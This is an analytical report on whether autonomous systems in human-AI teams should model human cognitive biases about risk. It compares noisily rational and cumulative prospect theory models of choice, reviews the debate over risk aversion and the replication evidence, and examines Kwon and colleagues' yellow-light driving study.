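# Is It a Safety Risk for Autonomous Systems to Ignore Human Cognitive Biases in High-Stakes Teams?

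## What human-AI teaming is and what the argument claims

Human-AI teaming is work that people and autonomous systems do together, in which each must account for what the other is about to do. The US National Academies' report on AI in military operations, *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), uses "team" for any group of people and AI systems that must coordinate to finish a task. Every AI system in such a team acts on some expectation of how the people around it will behave. Many designers assume that people are rational and choose the best option, apart from occasional slips. Critics argue that this assumption fails when choices are risky, that the failures damage coordination and trust, and that this is a safety hazard in dangerous work.

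*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), a robotics paper from Stanford, starts with an autonomous car waiting at a junction to turn left across oncoming traffic. A human driver is approaching from the other side, and the driver's light has just turned yellow. The car can turn if the driver stops, but they will collide if it turns while the driver is trying to beat the light. The car could wait until the oncoming lane is empty, but on a busy road it would then sit through one light after another.

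In this report, a human-AI team is one or more people and an autonomous system whose actions depend on each other in a shared task. The autonomous car and the human driver at the junction fit this definition because the right move for each depends on what the other does, and they share at least the narrow task of getting both vehicles through. They are a team only in a thin sense, since they have never met and exchange no messages, and the driver may not know that software is steering the other car. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments in the field, uses a stricter definition that excludes them. It reserves the term for people and machines that pursue shared goals, divide responsibilities and keep negotiating as they go. The National Academies committee emphasizes interdependence instead. By its account, a soldier's gun, helmet and map are not team members because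 they have no interdependent capabilities, and neither are several people who report separately to one officer and take separate orders. Kwon and colleagues also had people stack cups into a tower with a robot arm, which fits both the review's definition and the broader one used here.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would drop the word "team" and call these systems "supertools", because calling them teammates may mislead users about what a machine can do and who is in control. The committee kept the word but agreed that a human should be in charge. The choice of word makes little difference to the present dispute, since a supertool that moves by itself among people also has to predict their behavior.

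### Why the car needs a human model

A human model is whatever a machine uses to predict what a person will do. It can be explicit, such as an equation that gives the probability of each action, or implicit in a rule. For example, the rule "never turn until the lane is clear" amounts to assuming that any driver might run any light.

The simplest explicit model is the rational one, in which the person always takes the action with the highest expected reward, meaning the sum of each outcome's reward multiplied by its probability. Roboticists more often use the noisily rational model, in which the person usually takes the best action but sometimes, at random, takes a worse one. A single number controls how often this happens. The same researchers explain in an article for the Stanford AI Lab that no value of that number makes a worse action the most likely one; at the noisiest setting, all actions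 are equally likely. Their replacement uses cumulative prospect theory, a 1992 model by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people respond to distorted versions of both the rewards and the odds.

These models don't have to describe what people think. The National Academies committee contrasts a theory of mind, which ascribes beliefs and intentions, with a theory of behaviour. Researchers generally credit working animals with the second, as when a dog learns what its handler does in a given context. A machine may need only a theory of behaviour. It can also fail when no cognitive bias is involved. The committee describes a study of a three-member crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft, in which one member was software. The software could exchange messages with the two people in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what information they needed. They had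 to ask, which delayed the processing of targets. The people then began to behave like the software, and coordination broke down across the whole crew.

The harm a poor human model can do depends on the direction of its error. In the Stanford paper's opening example, a driver has a 95% chance of getting through the light before it turns red. The driver should still stop, because a ticket or a crash would be so bad, but speeds up out of a taste for risk. An autonomous car with a noisily rational model predicts a stop and turns into the driver's path, so the two could crash. But when Kwon and colleagues surveyed 30 people about a similar junction, most said they would stop, even when the light turned red only 5% of the time and the fines at stake made accelerating the better choice. With drivers this cautious, a car using the same model would wrongly predict that they will keep going, and would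 lose only a few seconds by waiting.

### Bias, random error, false belief and preference

Kwon and colleagues define a cognitive bias as "a systematic error in judgment". It is safer to define it as a systematic, and so predictable, departure from a stated standard of good judgement or choice. The standard has to be stated because the same choice can depart from one standard and meet another.

Their usual example is a choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100. Suppose four people do so.

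One person who takes the certain $100 meant to take the gamble but pressed the wrong key, a random error that would mostly average out over twenty repetitions. Another has misheard the odds and thinks the chance of winning $130 is 70%, which would make the gamble worth $91. The choice is sound given that belief, since anyone who thinks the chance is below about 77% should take the $100, but the belief is wrong. A third person owes $100 in rent tonight and has no great use for another $30, so the choice reflects a preference. The last person knows the odds, has no special need for $100, and would say on reflection that the aim is to earn as much as possible on average, yet takes the certain sum every time. This is a bias by a standard that the person accepts.

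A machine that watches only one choice can't tell the four people apart. Repeating the choice will expose the slip, and telling everyone the true odds will expose the false belief. The tenant and the biased chooser are harder to tell apart because both keep making the same choice. The difference hardly matters for predicting what they will do, but it matters a good deal for how the machine might respond. For example, a countdown display beside the yellow light would help a driver who misjudges the time left, but not one who dislikes risking a collision.

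Descriptions of these models blur the same distinction. Kwon and colleagues write that their drivers "overestimated" the likelihood of a red light, but some of the questions gave the drivers the exact figure. A person can believe that the chance is 5% and still give it more than 5% weight in the decision. A curve fitted to people's choices cannot separate the belief from the weight.

### Whether refusing the gamble is a mistake

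Taking the $100 means giving up $4 in expected money. But under expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of rational choice, people should maximise average utility, where utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the person. For most people, the second hundred dollars is worth less than the first. If utility grows with the square root of the prize, the certain $100 has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an average utility of 0.8 × 11.4, or about 9.1, so refusing the gamble is rational. Collins points out in *Risk aversion is not irrational* that Kahneman and Tversky, who founded the research on biases, never called it irrational to prefer a sure thing with a lower expected value. They disputed that people always trade risk against reward in this way, since the same people gamble when the choice is between a sure loss of $800 and an 85% chance of losing $1,000.

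The orthodox defence explains too little at small stakes. People already have some wealth when someone offers them $100. Someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility, for whom every doubling of wealth is worth the same, values the gamble at about $103.97 and should take it. With the same utility function, only someone who owned less than about $290 should refuse. A more sharply curved utility function makes the problem worse. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. By this theorem, if expected utility theory describes someone who turns down a coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth, that person must also turn down a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, which nobody would do.

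The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that expected utility theory, the orthodox view, treats two kinds of caution as one. She imagines Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy, and Bob, who values the second $50 as much as the first but would rather be sure of $50 than risk ending up with nothing. Both prefer $50 to a coin-flip for $100. The theory has to explain both preferences by the shape of the utility function, which is right for Alice but wrong for Bob, because he cares about the gamble as a whole, and in particular about how badly it could turn out.

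The Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, shows that no choice of utilities makes the theory fit people like Bob. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference implies that 0.10 times the utility of $5 million is greater than 0.11 times the utility of $1 million. The second preference implies the reverse, as we can see by subtracting 0.89 times the utility of $1 million from both sides.

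Buchak's alternative adds a third ingredient to utility and probability. For a gamble with two outcomes, its value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is the person's risk function, which rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that are merely probable count for less than their probability. Give Bob that function and let him value money dollar for dollar. The 80% chance of $130 is now worth 0.64 × $130, or $83.20, and he takes the $100. He does not need to be nearly so cautious, since any r(0.8) below about 0.77 will do. The same function can accommodate the Allais choices: the step from 99% to certainty carries more than nine times the weight of the step from 10% to 11%.

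Buchak, who summarizes her argument in *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), considers this rational and not merely common because beliefs and desires do not settle what to do when one option will probably achieve a modest goal and another has a small chance of achieving a better one. A person must also decide how much risk of something worse to accept for a chance of something better. Expected utility theory requires everyone to answer that question the same way, and Buchak thinks the arguments for this requirement fail.

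Buchak's critics object to her theory for conflicting reasons. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that rational agents judge whole courses of action, and that over a long course Buchak's theory recommends roughly what expected utility theory does. Someone who takes the $130 gamble in a thousand independent rounds has less than a one per cent chance of finishing behind someone who always takes the $100, so even Bob has little to fear. But a driver who may die at the first junction cannot count on a thousand rounds. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, replies that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. Her theory would then be unnecessary, but Bob's preferences would still be rational. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) sides with Buchak against the orthodox theory but faults hers for breaking another plausible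 rule, that someone indifferent between two options should not mind leaving the choice to chance.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked subjects which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to obey, gave them lotteries to choose between, and then showed them where they had broken their own rules. Many revised their choices to fit the rules. But Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, went through the same data axiom by axiom and found that the result came from two of them, neither of which was independence, the axiom that the Allais choices violate. They suspect that people may fail to spot breaches of the harder axioms, so the absence of the result for those axioms is weak evidence that the breaches are deliberate.

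Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested whether people avoid risk because they misunderstand the odds and prizes. Subjects chose between a sure sum and a chance of $30, with the sure sum always one dollar above or below the gamble's average. A person indifferent to risk would take the sure sum half the time, but subjects took it 74% of the time. Before each choice they filled in a table of the odds and prizes. Those who got the table right were, if anything, more cautious, choosing the sure sum 75% of the time, against 67% where the table contained errors. The table is far from a perfect test of understanding, as it missed a substantial share of plain errors in tasks with no risk. Still, confusion about the odds and prizes does not look like the main explanation.

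It therefore remains open whether a person who takes the $100 is making a mistake, so "bias" in the rest of this dispute can only mean a departure from maximising expected reward, whether or not that departure is foolish. This definition is enough for a car that has to predict a driver, but a system meant to correct people's choices also requires evidence that those choices are mistakes.

### Two families of bias

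The driver at the yellow light is choosing under risk. A person in the seat of the autonomous car is supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, but might stop looking up after a month of uneventful trips. This person would also be predictable and dangerous, but the standard here is instead how far to rely on the machine, given how reliable it is.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, give an invented example in which an AI system advises air traffic controllers on where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. Its advice is often too hard to understand in the time available. One controller learns to ignore it, which they call disuse, and another follows it without understanding it, which they call misuse. The corresponding tendencies are algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's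 output at all, and automation bias, a tendency to follow that output in place of one's own checking or judgement. Tong's (2026) review of the field, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, mentions both as risks of presenting a machine as a teammate.

Debates about human bias and machine safety often mix biases about risk with biases about reliance, which makes the case for modelling either look stronger than it is. Cumulative prospect theory has no term for how much a person trusts an autopilot, so an accident in which an operator stopped checking the machine is not evidence that the machine needed a better model of risk attitudes. Both kinds of bias can affect the same decision, as when someone deciding whether to grab the wheel weighs the risk and judges how far to trust the machine. Even then, the two need different measurements and probably different remedies.

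### The argument in five premises

Kwon and colleagues put their thesis in a line: "robots must recognize that people behave suboptimally when risk is involved". A good deal lies between the psychology and the "must". Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. People who face risk depart systematically from maximising expected reward.
2. Machines whose human models leave this out mispredict what people will do.
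3. Misprediction harms coordination between people and machines, and people's trust in the machines.
4. In high-stakes work, this harm to coordination and trust leads to serious harm.
5. Explicit models of bias prevent more harm than they cause, and more than the alternatives do.

The first four premises, if true, establish only that there is a risk. The recommendation that engineers model the biases depends on premise 5, which is a comparison. Someone could accept the first four and still prefer a car that creeps forward, signals its intention and keeps enough room to brake whatever the driver does.

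Premise 1 can hold even if people are rational. Buchak's Bob departs from maximizing expected reward as reliably as any biased person, so a car that ignores his caution will mispredict him too. Premise 2 applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. When Kwon and colleagues gave surveyed drivers options with very different expected rewards, the drivers chose the better one in 93% of trials, so a noisily rational model should do well there. The mispredictions cluster where the person's options are nearly equal in value. These errors can still be dangerous, because a choice that is nearly a toss-up for the driver can decide whether the car gets hit.

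Premise 4 depends on what counts as high-stakes. Larwood and colleagues apply the term to systems in which errors have severe consequences, uncertainty is high or time is short, and oversight has little chance of reversing an error. The left turn meets all of these criteria. The cup tower does not, because participants just lost some points when it collapsed, and the researchers used the distance the robot arm had to travel as their indicator of safety. Such results can support the claim about coordination but provide very little evidence about injuries.

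The serious harms in premise 4 also come in two sizes that need separate evidence. A crash at a junction is a local accident that harms the people in and around the cars. Investigators can reconstruct it, and ongoing traffic supplies more data on how drivers behave. A mistaken military escalation is a catastrophe. For example, a warning system might misread an adversary's precautions as preparations for an attack, and commanders might respond in kind. The harm would reach far beyond anyone whose behaviour the system misjudged, and there is no series of earlier cases on which to test the system's model of human behaviour. More people are also involved, some of whom may be trying to mislead the system, and a survey about yellow lights is a poor guide to how any of them will behave. A 2012 US Department of Defense policy, which the National Academies committee quotes, required autonomous weapons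 to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy requires people to take part more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it in real time. If a commander must decide whether to attack in response to a machine's warning, biases about reliance affect whether the commander stops a false alarm at least as much as attitudes to risk do.

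## How people choose under risk and how machines model it

Premise 2 of the argument is that machines mispredict people if their human models leave out departures from expected reward. This follows partly from algebra, because the formula that most roboticists use cannot produce certain patterns of choice, no matter how much data they fit it to.

### The noisily rational model

Suppose a person can take any of several actions, and write R(a) for the expected reward of action a. In the version that Kwon and colleagues use, the probability that the person takes action a is

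P(a) = exp(θ × R(a)) / Σ exp(θ × R(b))

where the sum runs over every available action b, including a. Roboticists call θ the rationality coefficient, and it can be zero or any positive number. The exponential turns every reward into a positive number, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

With two options, the probability of choosing each depends only on θ times the gap between their expected rewards. An 80% chance of $130 has an expected reward of $104, which is $4 more than a certain $100. In this choice, the model's probability that the person gambles is 50% if θ is 0, 60% if it is 0.1, 88% if it is 0.5, and 98% if it is 1. As θ grows further, the model approaches the rational one, in which the person always gambles. The value of θ depends on the units, so a designer who counts in cents has to divide it by 100. Since only the gap matters, the model gives the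 same probabilities for a choice between a certain $4 and nothing.

In the model, the chance of taking the option with the lower expected reward is 1 / (1 + exp(θ × gap)). Neither θ nor the gap can be negative, so the exponential is at least 1 and the chance is at most one half. If three-quarters of people take the certain $100, the model's closest prediction is half, with θ set to 0. With θ at 0, it also predicts that half would take a certain $100 over a certain $130. A negative θ would raise the predicted share above half, but the model would then make the absurd prediction that most people prefer the certain $100 to the certain $130. According to the Stanford AI Lab article, the model is adequate when rewards are certain. The limit matters little there, since few people knowingly take the smaller of two certain sums.

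A designer can loosen the limit by changing what counts as reward. If R is the average square root of the prize, as in the orthodox defence of taking the sure $100, the same formula favours that choice. Kwon and colleagues write that it is "impossible to model suboptimal humans" with this formula, but that is true only if R has to be in dollars or points.

This repair fails for the Allais pattern. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave a version of it to 156 money managers, with prizes that depended on how far the Dow Jones index moved by the next day's close. In the first problem, one option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35 points, and $75,000 if it rose by more than 35. The sure $25,000 was chosen by 68% of the managers. The second problem removed the $25,000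 that both options paid when the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, and only 23% chose the option that had been certain. Removing the same payment from both options leaves the gap in expected utility unchanged, so a noisily rational model has to predict the same share in both problems, whatever utilities the designer gives it.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman meant their theory to describe how people choose, not how they should choose. It has a reference point, a value function, a set of weights and a rule for choosing.

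The reference point separates gains from losses. It is often what the person has, but it can also be what they expect or feel entitled to. The theory does not specify how people settle on a reference point, so whoever applies the theory has to choose one. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that "no formal theory of framing is available".

The value function then converts each gain or loss into a subjective value. With the 1992 median parameters it is

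v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

An exponent below 1 means each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before, so a gain of $200 is worth 1.84 times as much as a gain of $100. The loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 means a loss hurts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size pleases. The exponents for gains and losses are separate parameters that happen to have equal values.

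The evidence for loss aversion came from coin-flip bets. The median subject needed a possible win of $61 to risk losing $25, and $202 to risk losing $100. The fitted formulas reproduce such answers only roughly. For the $100 bet, the median parameters (with the weights below) imply a required win of about $274.

Probability weights take the place of probabilities. For a gain with probability p, the weighting function is

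w⁺(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61)

The function for losses, w⁻, has the same form with 0.69 in place of 0.61. If the parameter were 1, the weight would equal the probability. Below 1, the curve is steep near impossibility and near certainty and flatter in between:

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
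| 50% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 theory transformed the probability of each outcome separately, which gave implausible results when a gamble had many outcomes. Suppose a gamble has ten prizes between $95 and $99, each with a 5% chance, and otherwise pays nothing. If each prize gets a weight of 0.13, the weights add up to 1.3, and the theory values the gamble above a certain $100, though nobody would prefer it. To avoid this, the theory had to assume that people discard plainly inferior options before they start weighing.

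The 1992 version transforms cumulative probabilities instead. The weight on a gain is w⁺ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w⁺ of the chance of doing strictly better. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die roll in which the player wins the number rolled, in dollars, if it is even and loses that amount if it is odd. The $6 prize gets a weight of w⁺(1/6), or 0.24. The $4 prize gets w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), or 0.10, and the $2 prize gets w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3), or 0.08. All three are equally likely, but the best prize has more than twice the weight of either of the other two. Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst. The game is worth 50 cents a throw on average, yet with the median parameters its value is about −1.4, so the theory predicts that people will decline to play. Buchak's function r, from the debate over whether caution is rational, also weights outcomes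 by rank, but it has no reference point and does not treat losses separately.

The value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's subjective value multiplied by its weight. In the 1992 theory, the person takes the option with the highest total. Real choices are noisier, so Kwon and colleagues put the total into the noisily rational formula in place of expected reward. They also rescale the weights to add up to one, whereas in the original theory the weights may have a different sum when a gamble mixes gains and losses. The resulting model has six adjustable parameters (two exponents, the loss-aversion coefficient, two weighting parameters and θ), compared with one in the noisily rational model.

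### Three gambles

In a choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130, both prizes are gains if the reference point is current wealth.

Certain $100: 100^0.88 = 57.5

80% chance of $130: 0.607 × 130^0.88 = 0.607 × 72.5 = 44.0

The theory predicts that people will choose the certain $100, because the gamble is only as attractive as a certain payment of about $74. This preference comes mostly from the probability weighting, which treats an 80% chance as if it were 61%. With θ at 0.1, the formula of Kwon and colleagues gives the certain $100 a 79% chance of being chosen, which no setting of the noisily rational model could produce.

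The next choice is between a certain 20 points and a gamble with a 20% chance of 105 points and an 80% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth 21 points on average. Kwon and colleagues offered these odds and prizes to people building cup towers with a robot, and most took the certain 20.

Certain 20 points: 20^0.88 = 14.0

20% chance of 105 points: 0.261 × 105^0.88 = 0.261 × 60.1 = 15.7

Here the theory and expected reward both predict that people will take the gamble, but most people turned it down. The theory predicts the gamble because the chance of winning the prize is small, and its weighting function overweights small probabilities.

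Now suppose people think of the 20 points as already theirs. Taking them changes nothing, so the sure option is worth 0. Winning the gamble is a gain of 85 points, and failing is a loss of 20.

Certain 20 points: 0

20% chance of 105 points: 0.261 × 85^0.88 − 0.669 × 2.25 × 20^0.88 = 13.0 − 21.0 = −8.0

The prediction changes to the sure option, although the points and odds are the same. (With rescaled weights, the gamble comes to −8.6.) Any loss-aversion coefficient above about 1.4 produces this change.

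Shifting the reference point is one way to get the right answer. Another is to keep it at zero and lower the exponent from 0.88 to 0.80, which makes the model narrowly favor the certain 20 points. Published estimates of the exponent differ by far more than that. Camerer and Ho's 1994 estimate was below 0.4, and Abdellaoui's 2000 estimate was 0.89. Saying that a robot "uses cumulative prospect theory" therefore doesn't specify its predictions, which depend on the fitted parameters and the reference point. If an engineer fits six numbers to the share of people who picked one tower, a close fit to that share hardly tests the model.

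The reference point affects how people choose. Tversky and Kahneman asked subjects to compare coin flips. When the worse outcome went from losing $20 to losing $50, the better one had to rise from winning $50 to winning $112 to make up for it. They then added $70 to the amounts they offered, so that every outcome was a gain. When the worse outcome fell from $50 to $20, the better one had to rise only from $120 to $149. Subjects therefore required an extra $62 to accept a loss that was $30 larger, but only $29 to accept a gain that was $30 smaller.

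### How well the theory holds up

The 1992 parameters come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. They received $25 whatever they chose. When the probability of a gain or loss was at least one half, the students avoided risk in 88% of their answers about gains and sought it in 87% of those about losses. When the probability was 10% or less, both tendencies reversed, and they sought risk in 78% of answers about gains and avoided it in 80% of those about losses. Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all of it.

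Because of this pattern, a car that learns a single setting for a driver's caution cannot predict the driver's choices both when a red light is unlikely and when it is likely. In the survey by Kwon and colleagues, running the red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning a rental car late. When the light has a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating costs $25 on average, but with the median parameters it feels as bad as a certain loss of about $41. The theory therefore predicts that a driver facing a $30 late fine will stop, although accelerating is cheaper on average. At a 95% chance of red, accelerating costs $475 on average but feels like a certain loss of only $416, so the same driver is predicted to run the light when the late fine is $450, although stopping is cheaper.

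Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 20 questions from the original 1979 prospect theory study to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Of the 13 contrasts between pairs of questions on which the original study based its conclusions, 12 replicated in the pooled data, though 77% of the effects were weaker than in 1979. Prospect theory fit 91% of the pairs of answers, but almost half of those also fit expected utility theory. Only 47% of all pairs fit prospect theory alone.

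The failure was in the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses. One contrast testing this effect replicated in only 16% of the countries and another in 63%, while the contrasts for the theory's other effects replicated in every country. This weakens the prediction about the driver who runs a light that is 95% likely to be red, because that prediction depends on people seeking risk to avoid a loss. The study also tested only the direction of people's preferences and did not estimate the 1992 parameters, so it doesn't support using 0.88 or 2.25 in a robot's model of people.

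The majority choices in a group can follow a pattern that most individuals show only occasionally. The most common score among these participants was five out of 13 contrasts that only prospect theory could explain. In an earlier study by Millroth and colleagues, mostly of people who were poor with numbers, the most common score was two. The average tendency may be enough for a car that encounters thousands of drivers once each, but a robot that works with one person needs information about that person, and the evidence on individuals is worse.

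When Tversky and Kahneman asked their students to value the same gamble on different days, the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.55. A student's caution about likely gains barely predicted the same student's caution about unlikely losses, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the answers showed no general trait of risk aversion. Frey and colleagues reached a similar result on a larger scale in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), with 39 measures of risk-taking and about 1,500 adults. People's answers to questionnaires about risk agreed with each other and stayed fairly stable over six months, but their choices in laboratory gambles were neither consistent with each other nor stable over time. This is a problem for a machine that infers a person's parameters from a few observed choices and then uses them in another task. Kwon and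 colleagues warn that their model can overfit when data are scarce.

Prospect theory also rests mainly on questions that state the odds. In *Decisions from experience and the effect of rare events in risky choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered some people a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. Only 36% took the gamble, as the theory predicts. Others did not see the odds but could sample the outcomes by pressing two buttons as often as they liked before choosing, and 88% of them took the gamble. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, more than the certain 3, so the noisily rational model would have been right about the second group but not the first.

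The gap arises partly because people stop sampling too soon. Someone who has approached a traffic light ten times, with a 5% chance of it turning red each time, has a 60% chance of never having seen it turn red, and may act as if it never does. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A meta-analytic review of two modes of learning and the description-experience gap*, combined data from more than 6,000 people and found that small samples were the largest single cause of the gap, but a smaller gap remained when people had seen a representative sample. Drivers learn about traffic lights mostly from experience. If a car's model of drivers assumes they give rare dangers too much weight, because students reading percentages did so, the car could make the dangerous error of overestimating how cautious drivers will be.

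### Do the patterns come from risk?

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) questioned whether these patterns have much to do with risk. He asked people to value sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 that held $25 and 10 that were empty. In the lottery version, a computer opened one box at random and paid out its contents. In the version he calls a mirror, it paid the average of all the boxes. The mirror in this example pays $22.50 for certain, so a person who values it at any other amount is making a mistake.

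As with lotteries, people paid too much for mirrors in which few boxes held money and too little for those in which most did. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who strayed further from the average with one also tended to do so with the other (a correlation of 0.62). When Oprea used students and raised the stakes fivefold, the figures fell to 82% for the fourfold pattern and 54% for loss aversion. He concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated object is worth.

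Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) replied to Oprea that 75% of his subjects had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the remaining quarter, the median subject valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21% of the subjects gave incoherent answers, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Confusion alone could produce Oprea's pattern, because someone who answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will average near the middle, which is too high for the 10% chance and too low for the 90% chance.

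Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, pointed out that his critics had also switched from the mean to the median. On average, even the subjects with no comprehension errors misvalued mirrors in the direction of prospect theory, and about three-quarters of all deviations went that way. He added that the comprehension questions were meant to train subjects, whose errors fell quickly as they progressed. He also denied that his paper rejects prospect theory, which has always been a description of what people do.

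His reply about the means doesn't resolve the objection about random answers. The scale leaves much more room to overvalue a $2.50 mirror than to undervalue it, so careless answers would also lean toward the pattern prospect theory predicts, and careless people would be careless with both lotteries and mirrors. Simple choices between two options avoid this problem because random answers to them tend toward 50:50. But the two studies that used such choices got conflicting results. Wu found that people treat lotteries and mirrors very differently, while Vieider, whose experiment Oprea cites, found nearly identical choices.

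Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that the same patterns can appear without risk and thinks this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky derived the theory from general facts about perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature, and never claimed that the behavior it describes was rational or confined to risk. On this view, complexity helps explain the weighting curve but does not replace it.

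Whether a curve reflects taste or confusion makes little difference when a machine only has to predict choices in a familiar setting, but it matters once the setting changes. Oprea found that changing how people were asked for valuations shifted those valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, so parameters estimated from a table of sure amounts on a screen may poorly predict the choices of a driver with two seconds to decide. A designer would have to refit the model in the setting where the machine will work.

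### Theories learned from data

With enough data, a computer can search for the curves itself. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks that could learn any function, but only within the limits of a given theory. One network could learn a nonlinear utility for money but had to use the stated probabilities unchanged, as in expected utility theory. Another could also learn a nonlinear weighting of probabilities, as in prospect theory, and it predicted people's choices better. The curves it learned closely resembled those that Kahneman and Tversky had drawn by hand.

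However, the networks did better than prospect theory when the value of one gamble could depend on what the other offered, which neither prospect theory nor the noisily rational model allows. The researchers simplified this into a model that mixes two utility curves and two weighting curves in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles. People seem to treat money and odds almost at face value in some choices and distort them heavily in others. This fits the idea that people simplify when a problem is hard, but does not prove it.

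Thomas and colleagues, in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), traced part of the new model's advantage to the data. When one gamble was plainly better than the other, the online participants still chose the worse one surprisingly often, and a network trained on their choices learned this noise. Networks trained on the online data did not transfer well to laboratory data, and vice versa. A robot company that bought a large set of online choices to model its customers would have the same problem.

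*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky et al., 2025) combines a psychological theory called BEAST with a standard machine-learning method. BEAST assumes that people estimate the average payoff of each option and also imagine a few ways that things could turn out. The hybrid predicted choices more accurately than dozens of behavioural models, including prospect theory, and neural networks trained on large datasets. Its accuracy also held up better in experiments unlike those it was trained on. Language models trained on human choices, such as Centaur, are another rival to prospect theory. Cumulative prospect theory is therefore no longer the most accurate model of risky choice, even for gambles with stated odds, but it still offers robot designers a small number of parameters with clear meanings.

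Almost all of these models require the probabilities and rewards a person faces as inputs, and a machine seldom has them outside the laboratory. Kwon and colleagues list this requirement among the limits of their own method. A robot can count how often a tower falls, and a car at a junction can estimate how long the light will stay yellow, but the car has no way to detect that an oncoming driver is late for a flight.

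## Whether misjudging a partner's attitude to risk spoils coordination

Premise 3 is that machines coordinate badly with people whose choices they mispredict. Testing it requires a task in which a machine acts on its prediction, because a wrong prediction does no harm if it doesn't change what the machine does. Kwon and colleagues, whose paper started this line of argument in robotics, ran one small experiment of this kind. Their other studies only compared predictions with people's choices.

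### Drivers at a yellow light

In the driving study, 30 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered a questionnaire about whether to run a yellow light or return a rental car late. The chance of the light turning red was either 5% or 95%. Some questions gave no figure, some gave the exact chance, and some gave a track record, such as 19 red lights among the last 380 cars that had accelerated. Some questions had an eight-second time limit and others had none. Everyone answered the timed questions first and the vaguest ones before the exact ones, so practice could explain any differences between those conditions.

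Most people chose to stop in every condition. Kwon and colleagues fitted a noisily rational model and a prospect theory model to the answers and measured each model's error by its Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted shares match the real ones and grows as they differ more. They reported the logarithm of this error, and lower values mean a better fit. The prospect theory model fit better, averaging −5.7 against −3.3 for the noisily rational model. If these are natural logarithms, −3.3 is about the error from predicting an even split when 64% of people stop, and −5.7 is about the error from the same prediction when 54% stop.

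All the advantage came from the questions with a 5% chance of red, where stopping was the worse choice by expected reward. When the chance was 95%, stopping was the better choice and the two models were about equally accurate. The researchers also scored both models on the answers they had used to fit them, which favours the model with six adjustable numbers over the model with one.

When drivers are this cautious, the noisily rational model's error only makes the car wait unnecessarily. The survey found no condition in which most people accelerated against their own interest, the behaviour that could cause a crash.

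Kwon and colleagues covered that case with simulated drivers, keeping the chance of a red light at 95% and varying the share of drivers who accelerated anyway. When most of them accelerated, only the prospect theory model could match their behavior. This result follows from the models' formulas, so it is not evidence that real drivers behave this way.

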